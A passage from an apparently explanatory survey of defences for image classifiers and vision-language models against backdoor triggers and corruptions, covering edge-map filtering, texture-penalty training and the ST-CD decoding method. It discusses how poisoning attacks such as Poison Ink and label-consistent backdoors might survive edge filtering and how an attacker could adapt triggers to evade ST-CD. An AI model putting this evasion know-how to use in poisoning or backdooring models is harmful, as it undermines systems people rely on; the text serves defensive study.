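*Poison Ink*, by Zhang and colleagues, hides its trigger in the colour of a photograph's edges, which it finds with Sobel or Canny. A black-and-white edge map discards that colour, and the edges themselves are also in the clean photograph, so the trigger may not survive. The attack could still work if its small changes pushed enough edges across the detector's threshold.

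Blurring can erase very fine stripes even at high contrast. In the example, if stripes of 50 and 200 are each one pixel wide, blurring turns every pixel into 125, leaving no edges. The coloured stripes in Singh and colleagues' patch were also one pixel wide, so a detector that blurs strongly might reduce their patch to a plain square, which could still work as a trigger.

A fixed threshold also makes some attacks that train with a faint trigger harder. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes training with a faint trigger, illustrated at strengths including 16, 32 and 64 steps, and then using a full-strength version against the finished model. If stripes like those in the example were 16 steps brighter and darker than the background, G would be 96 and the detector would discard them, so the network could not learn the trigger. At 32 steps, G would be 192 and the stripes would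 get through. The attacker would therefore have to make the trigger more visible in the poisoned training images, which would give people a better chance of noticing it.

The bold triggers that should get past an edge-based defence resemble some of those that CleanCLIP and PAR struggled to remove. Combining the defence with either cleaning method may therefore add little protection against them.

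### Penalising texture during training

Instead of removing texture from the picture, a developer can train the network to ignore it. Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, did this with a ResNet-50 classifier and ten ImageNet classes. They left each training picture unchanged or altered it with blur, speckle noise or a change of colour. A small extra network then tried to work out from the main network's features which of the four versions it had received. Its error L_adv trains the two networks in opposite directions. The extra network learns to reduce the error, while the main network's parameters θ move to increase it:

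θ ← θ + αλ · ∂L_adv/∂θ

Here α is the size of each training step and λ is the weight of the penalty. The main network gradually loses the features that reveal noise, blur or colour changes, which serve as a stand-in for texture. It also classifies objects by comparing parts of the image with learned examples of parts from each class.

Texture bias here means the share of cue-conflict images for which the network named the texture class. It fell from 55.1% to 29.7%, while the share for which the network named the shape class rose only from 19.1% to 29.8%. By the usual formula, shape bias rose from about 26% to 50%. But the share of images for which the network named neither class also rose, from about 26% to 40%, so it mostly learned to follow texture less and only partly to recognise shape better. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 99.1% to 98.2%.

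The researchers tested the new network on cue-conflict images with added speckle noise, not against an attacker. At the highest noise level, it recognised 48.1% of the shapes, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary network. The test favours the new network because speckle noise was also one of the alterations in its training. The test also doesn't show how the network would handle a perturbation optimised against it or a trigger made of bold shapes.

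Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea by building learnable edge detectors into CNNs, so that the networks could combine shape-like features with texture. They report that these networks were more accurate than the originals under three standard attacks, including PGD.

### Correcting for shape and texture in a vision-language model

Using only edges as input would probably reduce the performance of a VLM more than that of a classifier. Users ask VLMs about colours, materials and lighting, most of which an edge map discards, and an encoder such as CLIP's would probably need further training to handle edge maps well. Recent work on VLMs mostly leaves the image intact and adjusts how the model uses it.

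*Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) treats damage to shape and damage to texture as separate problems. Its method, ST-CD, changes how the model chooses each word of its answer and requires no training. It gives the model the original picture, an edge map that keeps mainly shape, and a jigsaw with its pieces out of place that keeps mainly texture.

The model scores every possible next word for each version of the image, and the method uses the scores from the two altered versions to correct those from the original. For example, if the texture of a noisy picture of a dog makes the model lean towards "bear", the jigsaw should reveal that tendency, and the method lowers the score for "bear". The method uses the edge map in the same way to correct answers that rest on a similar outline. It weights the two corrections by how informative each version's scores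 are. Unlike EdgeNetRob, it doesn't make the model prefer shape, because it also corrects mistakes that come from relying on shape.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 57.3% on pictures with two kinds of corruption at once, from 81.7% to 95.3% on partly covered pictures, and from 62.7% to 75.5% on compressed ones. The best competing methods were close behind, at 55.5%, 94.7% and 75.2%. The method takes 0.56 seconds per picture on average, about 1.5 times as long as a simpler method with one altered version.

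Its benchmarks use corrupted pictures, including real photographs with rain, haze and snow, but no pictures optimised by an attacker. The method might weaken some attacks. A small patch that makes the model give a planted answer may also work in the jigsaw, and the method would then lower the score for that answer. But an attacker who knew about the method could look for a pattern that works only in the original arrangement. No published study has tested either possibility.

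*SDCD* (2026) uses a similar approach to reduce hallucination, in which a model names objects that aren't in the picture. It traces part of the problem to vision encoders that infer objects from local texture. Hallucination also happens without an attacker, so reducing it doesn't establish that a model is harder to attack.

The best-known defences designed specifically to protect VLMs from attackers don't rely on edges. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several that require no retraining. CLIPure removes the effect of a perturbation before CLIP classifies the picture, and TTC adds a second perturbation that counteracts the attacker's.
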